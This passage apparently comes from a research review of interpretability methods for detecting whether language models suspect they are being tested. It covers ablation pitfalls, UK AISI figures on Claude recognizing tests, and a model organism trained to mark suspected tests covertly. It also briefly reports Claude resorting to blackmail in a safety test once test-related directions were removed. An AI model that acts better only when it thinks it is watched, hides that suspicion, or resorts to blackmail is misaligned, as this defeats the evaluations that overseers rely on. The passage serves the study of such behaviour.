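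Backup pathways can make a concept look unused when the model does use it. If a score is $\max(a, b)$ and both signals equal 5, removing either one alone leaves the score at 5, so each looks unused. Removing both lowers the score to 0. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, unless the researcher also blocks later layers from restoring it. Gurnee and colleagues did this by holding a concept's lens directions fixed at every layer.

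Long replies also complicate these checks, because the words a model writes become part of its input. For example, removing the directions for "fake" and "fictional" in a safety test can make Claude behave worse. A reviewer points out that this may be partly because the removal stops Claude from writing that it is in a test, which then affects what it does next. The reviewer still expects some effect beyond this, since Claude never resorted to blackmail before the removal, even in replies that didn't mention a test.

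### Beliefs with no known answer

Developers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. The model's written output is a poor guide to this. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterward (45.5% versus 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% versus 11.0%).

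Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the autoencoder's readings moved in the expected direction. They generated explanations of the model's states at 50 random tokens in each reply, and counted the conversation as test-aware if any explanation referred to a test.

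In the main experiment, the researchers made prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Across eleven evaluations, the rate of test-aware readings fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These readings were also more common on most evaluations than in a sample of real coding sessions, and their rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

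Each result has another possible explanation. Rewriting a prompt also removes the test's wording and format, which an explainer could detect regardless of what the model believed. The researchers tried to limit this by not counting explanations that only described a task's format. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but the explainer may just be reading the vector that the researchers added.

Even if the readings track a model's belief that it is being tested, the percentages don't measure how strong that belief is. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, and one mention were enough to mark a conversation as test-aware, checking 10 tokens would mark 10% of conversations, checking 50 would mark 39%, and checking 200 would mark 87%. In a test about blackmail, the autoencoder's figure was lower than the share of replies in which Claude openly said it suspected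 a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare conditions.

#### A model that marks its own suspicions

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label for each prompt by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it classifies the prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in almost every answer on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but in under 1% of answers on every benchmark when they stated in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation.

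They built linear probes, a Jacobian lens and an activation oracle on the original model, then used them to predict the symbol from the trained model's states just before it began reasoning. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
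| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study test awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (built to study test awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method worked on all four sets. The BBH scores are less impressive than they look, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 10 probes, of 22 ways to score the lens, and of 18 ways to score the oracle.

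The symbol is an imperfect label because it follows signs that a prompt is a test question, but not cues about the intent of a request, which the original model mentioned mainly on safety benchmarks. The further training may also have changed the model's states in ways that put methods built on the original model at a disadvantage. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test a natural language autoencoder, so it isn't clear whether one would predict the symbol better.
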